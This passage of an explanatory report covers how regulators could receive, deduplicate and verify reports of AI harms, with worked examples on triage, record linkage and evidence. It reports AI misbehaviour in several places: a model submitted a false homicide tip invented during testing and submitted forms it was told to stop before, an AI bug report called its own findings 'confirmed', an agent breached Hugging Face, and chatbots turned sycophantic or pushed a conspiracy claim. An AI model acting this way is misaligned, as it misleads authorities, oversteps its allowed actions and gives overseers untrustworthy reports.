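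One classification scheme used in the AIID labels each technical judgement "known" or "potential". Experts can change the label later, and researchers can exclude "potential" entries from their counts. A reporting form could label its answers in the same way. An analyst studying whether harms rose after a model update, for example, could then use only the reports whose dates are labelled "known".

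"Known" on a form means only that the reporter claims to know. A dishonest reporter will tick it as readily as an honest one, so the regulator should not turn it into a status label such as "confirmed" in the database.

### One identifier for a series of reports

Reporters often learn more after their first report. The heart patient might report from his hospital bed, send the discharge letter a week later and add his cardiologist's opinion in May. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that each report state whether it is an initial, follow-up or final one. The receiving body would give the initial report an identifier, which the reporter would quote in later ones. The system would automatically record the time of each submission.

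Without the identifier, staff could mistake the discharge letter for a second patient's report and count it as independent corroboration, when both documents rest on the same man's account. The time stamps also let a checker see how the story developed, including whether the patient first mentioned a warning in the chatbot's answer only after the company had produced its log.

The template calls this number an "incident ID", which could cause confusion because a nurse and a journalist may report the same incident independently. Each reporter's series needs its own number, and the database needs a separate incident number to link those series.

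### The FLARE-AI study

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, the AIID and MITRE ATLAS. They define a flaw as any condition or behaviour that could lead a system to violate a safety, security or similar policy, so a flaw need not have harmed anyone. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025.

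The forms had little in common. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The shortest form, which OpenAI runs through the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, had seven fields, and the longest, from MITRE ATLAS, had 53. People who file reports wanted short forms, while the organisations that receive the reports wanted more detail. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto's memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that a form allow as much information as possible but require very little. Longpre and colleagues eventually chose a similar approach.

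FLARE-AI, the open-source form that came out of the study, begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which further questions appear. The heart patient would see questions about his injury but could skip those about an attacker's methods. A "yes" to the third question stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to specialist authorities, because possessing or sending such material, even as evidence, may be a crime. Few of the other systems gave guidance on this.

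The form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The paper's technical appendix lists the compulsory fields as a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and a time stamp. Another passage gives the number as six to eight and makes contact details optional, so it is a little unclear exactly which fields are compulsory.

The compulsory fields are enough to send a report to the right place but not to check it. Session identifiers, steps for reproducing the problem and evidence files are optional, so a hurried reporter could complete every compulsory field and leave staff nothing to compare with a log. A regulator that adopted the form might add one compulsory question, such as "What evidence do you have, if any?"

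Anyone can fill in the form, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. The reporter can download the report or choose who receives it. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents sending one report to developers, coordinators and databases as one of the project's main contributions. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, and the paper describes no step for verifying the contents. Each recipient must decide whether to believe the report, and must contact the reporter if anything is missing. Five recipients might each ask the heart patient for the same letter, or each assume that another already has.

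Nobody has yet shown that the form produces better reports. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had previously found, and their complaints led to clearer wording and a description box for each uploaded file. These trials are evidence about ease of use, and Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effects on reporting rates and sorting speed to future research. They consulted developers, researchers, database operators and other specialists, but not ordinary users or injured people as such, so how well the form would work for the heart patient is mostly a guess.

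### The AIID's five questions

Once a form arrives, somebody has to decide whether it belongs in the database at all. The current AIID guide, which Atherton and McGregor issued on 1 October 2026, gives editors five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
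4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts, so that the record need not rest on speculation?

For the third question, editors consider whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system. If so, the report fails.

Suppose the heart patient sues, and his court filing becomes public. In it, he describes a particular evening and names the chatbot. He says he would have kept to his prescribed dose without its advice, so the harm probably would not have happened in the same way. He spent two nights in hospital, and the filing sets out the essential facts. The report passes all five questions, so the AIID can record it as an allegation.

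The guide gives an example of a report that fails the third question. A company collects employees' data for an AI programme and exposes it through badly set access controls. The report may be accurate, the event is specific and the harm may be serious, but no AI component played a part in the leak. The same leak would have happened if the company had collected the data for its payroll.

Small changes to the heart patient's story would also change how the case is classified. If he had noticed the mistake and ignored it, the case would usually be an "issue", the guide's term for a hazard that has not yet led to an incident. If a pharmacist had stopped him just before he swallowed the extra tablets, it would be a near miss, because somebody outside the system prevented the harm. If the chatbot's own safety filter had blocked the answer, the case usually would not count even as a near miss.

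The test is good at removing irrelevant reports but does little to detect false ones. An invented story with a named chatbot, an injury and a plausible court filing would pass. Answering the third question also requires a judgment about what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. Paeth and colleagues accept that this answer may be unattainable, which is a good reason for the guide to require only "probably" at this stage.

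A regulator would have to change the fifth question, because private reports usually have no public source. It could instead ask whether the report identifies evidence that staff could obtain, such as a session link or a hospital record.

### How much checking a report should get

Reports that pass still differ in how much work they deserve. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no standard system for classifying incidents, and they list the standardisation of triage (sorting reports by priority) as an open problem. A simple rule can at least make the trade-offs visible. Let p be the probability that a report is true, H the value of the harm that the receiving body could still prevent if it is, and C the cost of checking. The check is worth doing if

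p × H > C.

This assumes that the check would settle the matter and that the body would do nothing without it. Putting a price on harm is crude, but a body that ranks reports by instinct makes the same comparison less openly.

A doubtful report can deserve more checking than a convincing one if it could prevent much more harm. Suppose a user reports that a chatbot misspelled his name on an invoice. The report is very likely true (p = 0.9), but preventing a repeat is worth perhaps $50, so the expected benefit is 0.9 × $50 = $45. A check would cost $200, so staff should file the report without one. They might give the heart patient's report only a 20 per cent chance of being true. But if the chatbot is giving other patients the same advice, preventing the harm might be worth $100,000. The expected benefit is then $20,000, which easily justifies a $2,000 check.

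H should cover everyone at risk, not just the person who filed the report. Academics told Longpre and colleagues that some faults that look minor in one conversation, such as a chatbot's habit of flattering its users, become serious across millions. FLARE-AI therefore asks separately about severity for individuals and for society.

Under this rule, a liar could command a regulator's attention by inventing a bigger disaster. If an anonymous email claims that a model is about to cause a billion dollars of damage, even a 1-in-10,000 chance that it is true would justify spending up to $100,000 on checking it. Staff can guard against this by estimating severity from specific facts instead of the reporter's adjectives, and by starting with the cheapest check that could discredit the report. If the model named in the email was not available on the date given, p drops sharply and the expensive check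 is no longer worthwhile.

### What two checks let through

Every check rejects some true reports and passes some false ones. Suppose a body receives 1,000 reports, of which 200 are true, and its screen passes 90 per cent of the true reports and 20 per cent of the false ones. The table shows the result, along with two possible second checks. The error rates are assumptions.

| Reports | True | False | Total | Share true |
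|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20 per cent |
| Pass the first check | 180 | 160 | 340 | 53 per cent |
| Also pass an independent second check | 162 | 32 | 194 | 84 per cent |
| Also pass a second check with a shared weakness | 162 | 128 | 290 | 56 per cent |

Nearly half of the reports that pass the first screen are still false because, although it passes only a fifth of false reports, it started with four times as many false reports as true ones. The screen is still useful. It raises p for a typical surviving report from 0.20 to 0.53, and staff need to pay for a second check on only 340 reports instead of 1,000.

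An independent second check with the same error rates raises the share of accepted reports that are true to 84 per cent. But the two checks together reject 38 true reports, 20 at the first and 18 at the second, so about one in 21 of the 806 rejected reports is true. Staff would not normally notice the loss, because nobody verifies rejected reports. They could estimate it by fully investigating 100 rejected reports chosen at random, which should turn up about five true ones.

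The share of passed reports that are true depends heavily on how many of the incoming reports are true. If only 20 of the 1,000 were true, the same first check would pass 18 true reports and 196 false ones, so only 8 per cent of the passed reports would be true. A large increase in false reports can therefore make the check's output less reliable even if the check is as accurate as before.

Two checks are independent in this calculation if false reports that passed the first are no more likely than other false reports to pass the second, and the same holds among true reports. Two people who both judge whether a screenshot looks real are not independent checks, because a good forgery will probably fool both. The last row of the table shows the result if such forgeries make up most of the 160 false reports that passed the first check, so that the second check passes 80 per cent of the 160.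 The share of true reports rises only from 53 to 56 per cent, and the body still loses 18 more true ones.

Adding a third person to look at the screenshot would have the same problem. Searching the company's log is a better second check because a forger who can edit a picture usually cannot edit the log. But the company controls the log and may prefer not to find anything.

### A fast route for urgent reports

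Full verification can take weeks, and the chatbot may keep giving the same advice in the meantime. Suppose that checking the heart patient's report will take ten days, that the report has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and that if it is true the chatbot will injure one more person every two days. Waiting would lead to an expected 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 injuries. A private warning to the company might take up a few hours of an engineer's time, so the body should send the warning first and finish checking afterwards.

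California's 24-hour deadline for the most urgent mandatory reports applies only to the developer, so a body that takes voluntary reports would have to set its own response deadline.

A report should qualify for the fast route if the alleged harm is severe, could happen again within days, and somebody can act on it now. Staff should decide this themselves, since a rival or an impatient customer has an incentive to tick a box marked "urgent". Staff could also relax the screen for severe reports by accepting any that pass either of two independent checks. With the error rates above, that would keep 198 of the 200 true reports instead of 162. It would also let through 288 false ones, so the rule makes sense only when the next step takes little work.

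The first steps on this route should be private and easy to reverse. Staff can call the reporter, ask the company to preserve its logs and look for the fault, and alert another agency if lives are at risk. If the report turns out to be false, the company will have lost an afternoon's work. A public accusation could do damage that a correction wouldn't fully repair, so the regulator should verify the report before making one and keep the record marked as unverified until then.

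## Handling duplicates, campaigns and machine-written reports

Some problems show up only when staff look at several reports together. Suppose forty reports arrive in one weekend, all alleging that the same chatbot told people to double their heart medicine. They might come from forty patients, one patient who submitted the same report repeatedly, members of a campaign group, or a script that invented them all. If the receiving body counts each report as a separate confirmation, one person can make a rare fault look widespread, but deleting the reports as spam may mean ignoring a fault that is putting people in hospital.

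### What lies behind similar reports

| Origin | Typical signs | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Several witnesses to one event | Same time and place, but each account has details the others lack | Link the reports to one incident and keep every account |
| One person reporting twice | Same contact details, attachment or chat session | Add the new report to that reporter's series |
| Organised campaign | Shared paragraphs, a burst after a public appeal, real people who reply when contacted | Group the reports and ask each person what happened to them |
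| Text generated in bulk | Dead or newly created addresses, regular timing, nobody who can supply evidence | Hold the group together and check a sample |

Campaigns and machine-written reports can overlap. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had generated about 7.7 million comments opposing the repeal, using invented names. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for another 8.5 million supporting it, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to take part. A real name on a report therefore does not prove that the named person sent it.

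Similar wording across reports is weak evidence of bad faith. Injured people may copy a template from a charity or a lawyer because they don't know how to write a complaint. People writing in a second language may ask a chatbot to draft one, and chatbots tend to produce the same stock phrases. Reports of a real fault can also be alike, since patients who got the same bad answer from a chatbot may all quote the same sentence. Varied wording doesn't show that reports are independent either, because a language model can rewrite one invented story in many styles.

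A better test is to ask for something that the shared text does not contain. Forty genuine patients should have forty different conversations, and many could supply a session link or describe what they did next. Staff could start with ten reporters chosen at random. But suppose four of the forty are genuine and would answer. The chance that a sample of ten misses all four is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

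Ten failures would justify giving the group a lower priority, but not deleting it.

### Scoring a possible duplicate

Probabilistic record linkage estimates whether two records refer to the same thing when they share no identifying number. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out its theory in 1969. A program compares the records field by field. For each field, m is the chance that the two records agree if they are duplicates, and u is the chance that they agree if they are unrelated. Agreement adds log2(m/u) to the score, and disagreement adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

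Suppose a nurse on the heart patient's ward also sends a report. The two reports are duplicates if they describe the same incident. The values of m and u below are invented. A receiving body would estimate m from pairs that its staff had confirmed as duplicates, and u from pairs drawn at random.

| Field | Result | m | u | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Agree | 0.95 | 0.30 | +1.66 |
| Date of the advice, within a day | Agree | 0.80 | 0.02 | +5.32 |
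| Kind of harm | Agree | 0.90 | 0.03 | +4.91 |
| Hospital | Agree | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.49 |
| Patient's age | Disagree | 0.90 | 0.05 | −3.25 |

The total is about 15.1. Since 2 to the power of 15.1 is roughly 36,000, this pattern is about 36,000 times as likely if the reports describe the same incident as it is if they are unrelated. However, most pairs of reports are unrelated, so the odds of a match are low before the comparison. If they start at 1 to 10,000, the comparison raises them to 36,000 to 10,000, or 3.6 to 1. The probability that the two reports describe the same incident is then 78 per cent, which is high enough to have a person review the pair but too low to let software merge the reports without review.

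A blank field does not change the probability. If the nurse had left the patient's age blank instead of guessing wrongly, the probability would have been about 97 per cent. This is another reason for a form to accept "unknown".

Agreement on something rare should count for more than agreement on something common. Both reports name a chatbot that appears in 30 per cent of all reports, so matching on it adds less than two points. A match on a specialist app that appears in one report in a thousand would add almost ten. The value of u can also change suddenly. If a faulty update brings in hundreds of reports about the same day, the chance that two unrelated reports share a date might rise from 0.02 to 0.30. The probability for the heart patient's pair would then fall from 78 to about 19 per cent. A program that kept the old value would merge reports about different victims of the update.

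The sum also assumes that the fields are independent. If the form asks separately for the kind of harm, the drug and the symptom, two reports may agree on all three because of a single fact, and adding all three scores would exaggerate the match.

In practice, the work goes in this order:

1. Put dates, product names and places into a standard format.
2. Choose which pairs to compare. A file of 10,000 reports contains almost 50 million pairs, so a program might compare only those that name the same product and fall in the same month.
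3. Score each pair.
4. Link the highest scores automatically, leave the lowest apart and send the middle group to a person.
5. Keep the original reports, so that staff can undo a wrong link.

Two reports can be linked without one corroborating the other. The nurse saw the effects of the overdose herself, so her report is independent evidence of the harm. But she may know about the chatbot's advice only because the patient told her, in which case her report just repeats his claim about it.

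### Matching reports by meaning

Field-by-field scoring works poorly on free text. In one AIID incident, a robot at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline reported 54 workers treated, and another reported 24 sent to hospital. A program comparing the two numbers would record a mismatch, though both articles describe the same accident.

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested software that compares meaning instead. They used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from the AIID's public snapshot of October 2024. A language model turned the title and description of each report and incident into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each report, the program ranked all the incidents by closeness, so an editor could pick from the top of the list.

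The models were trained on 75 per cent of the data and adjusted using another 12.5 per cent, which left 475 reports for testing. The best model put the correct incident among its top three suggestions for 98.2 per cent of the test reports. BM25, a standard method that counts shared words, did so for 58.4 per cent. The best model's score fell to 77.2 per cent when it was given only the titles. Results were slightly better for reports of below-average length than for longer ones. The whole experiment ran on one ordinary workstation, so a small receiving body could afford the method.

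A separate test added the training reports in date order, which is closer to how a real database grows. The right incident was in the top three for 92.1 per cent of reports with 571 training reports and 95.3 per cent with 2,855, with a dip to 88.3 per cent in between. At 95.3 per cent, an editor handling 475 reports would not find the right incident in the top three about 22 times.

The bigger limitation is that every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. Russo and colleagues measured how often the software finds an existing match, but not how often it correctly reports that there is none. A regulator needs to know both, because a program that always offers three suggestions could lead a tired editor to file a new danger under an existing incident. The test reports were also published documents that editors had already approved. Patients' reports may be harder to match,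 because two patients may describe the same fault in a few vague lines, whereas two journalists covering one accident usually name the same company and town. The study did not test the software in the AIID's daily work.

Similarity in meaning also cannot show whether two reports describe the same event or two similar ones. If a second patient takes a double dose on the same chatbot's advice a week later, the two reports will have nearly identical embeddings even though two people were hurt.

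### One incident, many sources

AIID editors have to make that distinction by hand. Under the rule Atherton and McGregor set out, editors add a new source about an event already in the database to the existing incident, whether the source is a second newspaper article, a lawsuit or a regulator's response. Before creating a record, the editor searches for the people, systems and places involved, for alternative spellings and for distinctive phrases. If a local paper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice is added to the same incident.

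The second heart patient would probably be a "variant", the guide's term for a distinct event involving the same system and substantially similar causes and harm. If the system is unknown in either case, the guide recommends linking the two as related incidents. It instructs editors who cannot decide to keep the report and ask for a review rather than guess.

An organised operation that uses AI to cause harm, such as a series of deepfakes aimed at one election, can have its own record. Individual events within it can have separate records if they are independently documented and useful to look up. The guide warns against creating a record for every post or victim. A regulator could treat campaigns of complaints similarly, with one record for the campaign and separate records for members who had suffered identifiable harm, so that publicity alone would not increase the number of recorded incidents.

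### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July 2026, the website where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders received a tip that no person had written. The tip concerned a crime rather than AI harm, but it came through the same kind of open form.

Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about a murder, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby at the time, although the page described no suspect. The company's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model left the optional name and contact fields empty, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says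 Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. The police had not known about the tip and found it in their records only after the company called, according to Anderson (2026), *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.

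The filter prevented wasted work, but officials did not explain why it caught the tip, so it is hard to know how much credit it deserves. If it flagged the tip because the contact fields were empty, it may also be discarding messages from frightened witnesses. Because nobody examined the flagged message, the police did not learn that an AI company's software was filling in their forms. The department also had a second defence, since staff vet every tip before passing it on and investigators look for corroboration.

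This case involved a single message rather than a flood, so limiting the number of submissions would not have helped. Nobody seems to have intended to mislead the police. Anthropic judged from the transcript that the model was producing example content, but said further analysis might change its view. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists wrongly submitting sensitive forms as one of four categories of behaviour. The company describes the real-world impact of all four as minimal, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

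In another test, the same model had instructions to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form several times by mistake because it predicted that another confirmation page would follow. A receiving body should expect accidental duplicates from software as well as deliberate ones. It could make the final submit button unmistakable and add a field for declaring that a program wrote or sent the report. An honest developer's agent might fill in that field correctly, but experience with paid bug reports suggests that people seeking a reward will not.

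### curl: when reports pay

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, and a small team looks after it. From 2019 the project paid people who found security flaws, and it eventually spent more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15 per cent of the submitted reports turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. In 2025, as language models made it easy to write a convincing technical report about a flaw that did not exist, the share fell below 5 per cent. The team had gone from reading about seven reports for each real vulnerability to reading more than twenty.

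Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, tried several ways to curb machine-written reports. He added a question asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, though not well enough. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. A few described genuine bugs, but none was a vulnerability, and sorting them out took the team a good while.

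The project ended the bounty at the end of that month. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it said the payments gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". curl still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, and it warns that it will ban and publicly ridicule people who waste the team's time.

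AI-written reports have continued to arrive, and some were invited. In May 2026 Stenberg described one that a new Anthropic model had produced under a programme for open-source projects, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In a passage reproduced in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he found the word amusing because the AI had confirmed them itself.

Reports made with AI can be useful. In September 2025 a researcher used AI tools to search curl's code and sent Stenberg a list of possible faults that led to dozens of fixes. He had the skill to judge which faults were worth sending, while most of the people filing invented flaws lacked that skill or did not use it.

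Removing the bounty, as curl did, is not an option for most AI regulators because they pay nothing for reports. Reports of harm also usually take longer to check than claimed software flaws, so the same number of bad reports would burden a regulator more.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints from the public about banks, lenders and other financial companies. Complaints rose from about 1.7 million in 2023 to about 3.2 million in 2024, and more than four in five concerned credit reports, the files lenders use when deciding whether to make a loan.

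Credit-reporting companies attribute much of the growth in complaints to credit-repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries in their files and may send complaints in a customer's name without disclosing their role. The firms' share is hard to measure because the complaints they send carry a real person's name and account details. Some of the disputed entries are wrong, regardless of who wrote the complaint.

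The CFPB does not verify every allegation. It forwards a complaint to the company, which is expected to respond within 15 days. The complaint becomes eligible for the public database once the company confirms a commercial relationship with the customer, or after 15 days if the company has not replied. The time limit prevents a company from keeping complaints out of the database by staying silent.

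Confirming that a complainant is a customer takes little work and removes many invented complainants. It does little against credit-repair firms, because their clients do have files at the credit-reporting companies. For AI harms, it would also exclude people who never used the product, such as a woman whose face appears in a deepfake but who has no account with the company that made the software. The check would work for the heart patient, who has an account and could let the CFPB's equivalent pass on his email address.

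The same system also shows the danger of treating mass submission as proof of bad faith. In January 2022 the CFPB published a report on complaints about Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three largest credit-reporting companies. The companies had reported giving relief, such as a corrected file, in nearly 25 per cent of the complaints it covered in 2019, but below 2 per cent by 2021. The CFPB criticised them for not answering complaints fully when they suspected a third party had sent them. Consumers are allowed to authorise someone to complain for them, so a complaint sent by a third party could still identify a real error in a file.

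The mix of complaints also changed, so the fall from 25 to 2 per cent does not measure how many valid complaints the companies dismissed. But if a regulator forwards reports to AI companies and lets them set aside any that look machine-written, it should expect some companies to apply that exception too broadly.

### Choosing remedies

| Remedy | What it stops | Honest reporters it may shut out |
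|---|---|---|
| Confirming contact details | Simple scripts, mistyped addresses | Anonymous employees, people without a safe email account |
| Limits on submissions | Floods from one account or network | Clinics, law centres and charities that report for many people |
| Deposits | Mass submission in the hope of a reward | Poor people, people without a bank card |
| Reporter track records | Repeat senders of bad reports | First-time reporters, including most injured people |
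| Automated classifiers | Obvious spam, copies of known text | People who write in a second language or use AI to draft |

Contact confirmation costs the least. The receiving body sends the reporter a link and moves the report forward once the reporter opens it. This step would probably have held back the Philadelphia tip, which gave no address. But it would also turn away frightened witnesses and employees who want to stay anonymous, unless they could use a coded online mailbox. Neither method will stop a determined sender for long, since an AI agent with its own email account can open a link.

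Delaying when staff read reports works better than limiting how many a sender can submit. If one network sends 500 reports in a day, staff can keep them all, group the similar ones and read a few from each group first. A hard limit of three a day per account would prevent a law centre from reporting all its clients' injuries promptly. It would also still let a spammer with 100 accounts send 300 reports a day. Registered organisations could have a higher limit if they name a person responsible for their reports.

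A deposit can make it unprofitable to submit invented reports in bulk. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000, and an invented report costs $1 to produce and has a 2 per cent chance of winning. The sender gains an average of $19 per report. If the project requires a $20 deposit and keeps it when it rejects a report, the sender loses an average of 60 cents instead. A serious researcher with an even chance of winning would expect to lose only $10 in deposits and would hardly notice. The heart patient, who expects no payment, would have to risk $20 to warn other people, and he might lose it merely because the company could not find his conversation. Deposits suit paid bounties but would be a poor choice for a public reporting form.

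Reporters' track records suit bounty programmes, where the same people report repeatedly, but most injured people report only once and have no record. If staff use past accuracy to set priorities, they should treat a first-time reporter as unknown, not as unreliable. A liar could also build a good record with ten small true reports, then use it to get a damaging false one accepted.

Automated classifiers are the most tempting remedy and probably the easiest to misuse. Whether AI wrote a report matters little to a regulator, because people can write false reports themselves and use chatbots to help draft true ones. Software that detects AI-written text also makes more mistakes with some groups of writers than with others. In a Stanford test in 2023, seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Both the detectors and the AI models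 have changed since then, so a receiving body would need to test any current product on its own reports.

Even a much better detector would block many reports written by people if it rejected reports automatically. Suppose software wrote 100 of 1,000 reports, and the detector flagged 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the 900 that people wrote. It would flag 140 reports, 45 of them written by people. Classifiers are more useful for grouping similar reports or finding copies of known text, with a person deciding what happens to each group.

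For a public form, the least harmful combination is probably confirming reporters' contact details while offering an anonymous alternative, grouping similar reports, and limiting the staff time spent on any one group. Some false reports would still reach the next stage, where staff can ask for the conversation.

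## Checking that the reported event happened

The heart patient can give staff a screenshot, a chat he exported from the app, and a discharge letter. The hospital can confirm the letter, but his evidence that the chatbot told him to double his dose is the screenshot and the exported chat, and he could have altered either.

### From screenshots to server logs

A screenshot is weak evidence because web browsers let users rewrite the text of an open page. A forger can change "do not double" to "double" and then take an ordinary screenshot. An analyst who looks for signs of image editing will find none, because nobody edited the image. The forger can also change any time recorded in the file. Cropping can make even a genuine screenshot misleading.

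A short video call is a better test. Staff ask the patient to open the conversation and reload the page. Reloading fetches the text from the company's server again, which removes any changes made in the browser. A forger could defeat this check by building a copy of the whole site, but that takes far more skill than changing one sentence.

A pasted transcript is easy to invent, but a long one gives staff more to check than a screenshot of one answer. For example, it might mention a feature that the company launched months after the supposed conversation. Its exact wording also helps the company search its records.

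Some chatbots let users create a share link to a copy of the conversation on the company's website. The patient can't edit that page, so a working link at the company's real address is good evidence that the exchange took place. However, some developer tools let the user write the chatbot's side of the conversation, so staff need to know which product created the link. The shared page may also leave out instructions saved in his account, such as one telling the chatbot to play a reckless doctor. He can delete the link later, so staff should save a dated copy at once. They should also keep the link private, since it exposes his medical details to anyone who has it.

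An account export can contain exact times, message identifiers and the conversations before and after. But it usually arrives as a file that the user can edit. It is stronger evidence than a share link only if the company sends it directly to staff or staff watch the user download it.

The company's server log is stronger evidence still because the reporter can't alter it, but even an honest company may search it incorrectly. The patient says the conversation took place at about 9 p.m. Pacific time on 3 March. Many systems record times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is eight hours ahead in early March, so such a log would date the conversation 4 March. An engineer who searched only 3 March could honestly report finding no record of it. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical problems in reconstructing incidents that involve several systems.

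Staff can test the company's search by holding five conversations of their own from ordinary accounts, noting the times, and asking the company to find those along with the patient's. If the company finds all five but not his, that counts against his report. Failing to find his is very little evidence against it if the company finds only two of the five.

The strongest evidence usually comes from comparing the company's log with a record kept by someone else the event affected, such as the State Department, on whose website Anthropic's model filed visa applications. The heart patient has no such record of the chatbot's answer. His pharmacy may have a record that he ran out of tablets early, which is evidence of the overdose but not of the chatbot's advice. His phone company may be able to show that he connected to the chatbot's servers that evening, but encryption would hide what he read.

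### What signatures and timestamps prove

A digital signature is a value that a computer calculates from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that somebody signed the file with the secret key and that the file hasn't changed since. A valid signature doesn't show that the contents are true, because the heart patient could sign a conversation he invented. The company's signature on an exported chat would be much stronger evidence, because he doesn't have the company's key.

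Email often carries a digital signature. If the patient complained to customer support and kept the original reply, staff can usually use the signature to check that the company's mail system sent it. Pasting the reply into a new message removes the signature.

A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time. An outside service signs the time together with the file's hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. The stamp does not show when the conversation took place, because a forger can write a transcript on Monday and have it stamped on Tuesday. It can show that the reporter did not copy later news. If the patient had his transcript stamped on 5 March and the company first admitted the fault on 20 March, he cannot have taken the details from the admission. The time on his own phone would not prove this, because he can reset the clock.

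Companies could use hashes to make their own logs more trustworthy. Each night, a company could send the regulator a hash of the day's log, perhaps 64 characters long, which would reveal nothing readable about its users. If the company later changed the log, the hash would no longer match. If the company also hashed each conversation and arranged the hashes in a tree, it could prove that one conversation was in the log without showing the others. This would not protect the regulator from entries that the company falsified or left out before it calculated the hashes.

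### How the AIID chooses among published sources

The AIID works mainly from published documents, so its editors face a different problem. Atherton and McGregor tell them to prefer, as the baseline for a record, the earliest reliable source that is not behind a paywall. For the incident's date, the order of preference is:

1. the date of the event;
2. the date the harm first occurred;
3. a supported date of filing or first report;
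4. the publication date, as a last resort.

Editors who prefer an early source are less likely to count copies as corroboration. Ten newspapers that repeat one news agency's story provide only one account of the event. If the source is public, readers can also check the editor's summary against it.

The earliest source may lack the most important fact. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor dated 20 July, describes the attacker as an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own the next day. The AI Incident Database (AIID) can attach the later source to the same incident if an editor notices it.

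A regulator that adopted the AIID's preference should also ask how each writer learned what happened. A journalist who has seen the company's log is a better source for what the chatbot wrote than one who has interviewed only the patient. The patient's court filing is public, but it is still his account. A judge's finding after both sides have presented evidence deserves more weight, even though it comes later.

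### Running the prompt again

Staff who can't get the log may decide to ask the chatbot the patient's question themselves. If it gives a safe answer, they have learned little, because the answers vary from run to run. If a fault appears with probability p in each independent run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

If a fault appears in 1 per cent of runs, there is about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) that 100 runs will all be clean, and about a 5 per cent chance that 300 will. Suppose staff initially think the report is 50 per cent likely to be true, and that the fault appears in 1 per cent of runs if it is. A hundred clean runs should lower their estimate to about 27 per cent, which is still too high to dismiss the report.

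Rarer faults take many more runs to detect. If a fault appears in a fraction p of answers, a tester needs about 3/p runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 per cent. That is nearly 3,000 runs for a fault that appears once in a thousand answers. If a million people asked about their medicine each month, that fault would still produce about 1,000 dangerous answers a month.

The arithmetic works only if staff are testing the same system. They would have to hold fixed:

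- the model version, meaning the exact release and not just the product's name;
- the settings, including randomness, safety filters and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model);
- the conversation history, including uploaded files and anything the chatbot remembered from earlier chats;
- the tools, such as web search, and what they returned at the time.

Usually only the company can restore all of these conditions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that a model may have no system prompt when a developer uses it through a programming interface. Testing the model that way could therefore give different results from the phone app, even with the same question and the same release.

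Some faults last only a few days. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of a change to its system prompt. Once the developers had reversed these changes, even thousands of tests that didn't reproduce the fault would have been no reason to doubt an earlier report.

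Agents are harder to test because they combine tools, data and other software while they work. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. A receiving body may need to reproduce the behaviour and, as a separate task, collect evidence of the original event.

If staff reproduce the dangerous answer, they know that the chatbot can give it, but not that it did so on 3 March. Reproducing it can still justify warning other patients before anyone has confirmed what happened to this one. A dishonest reporter could also have asked the question a hundred times and reported only the one bad answer, and the company's log would confirm that the conversation was real. Staff should therefore ask for the account's other activity that day, which would show the failed attempts.

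### The Tesla petition

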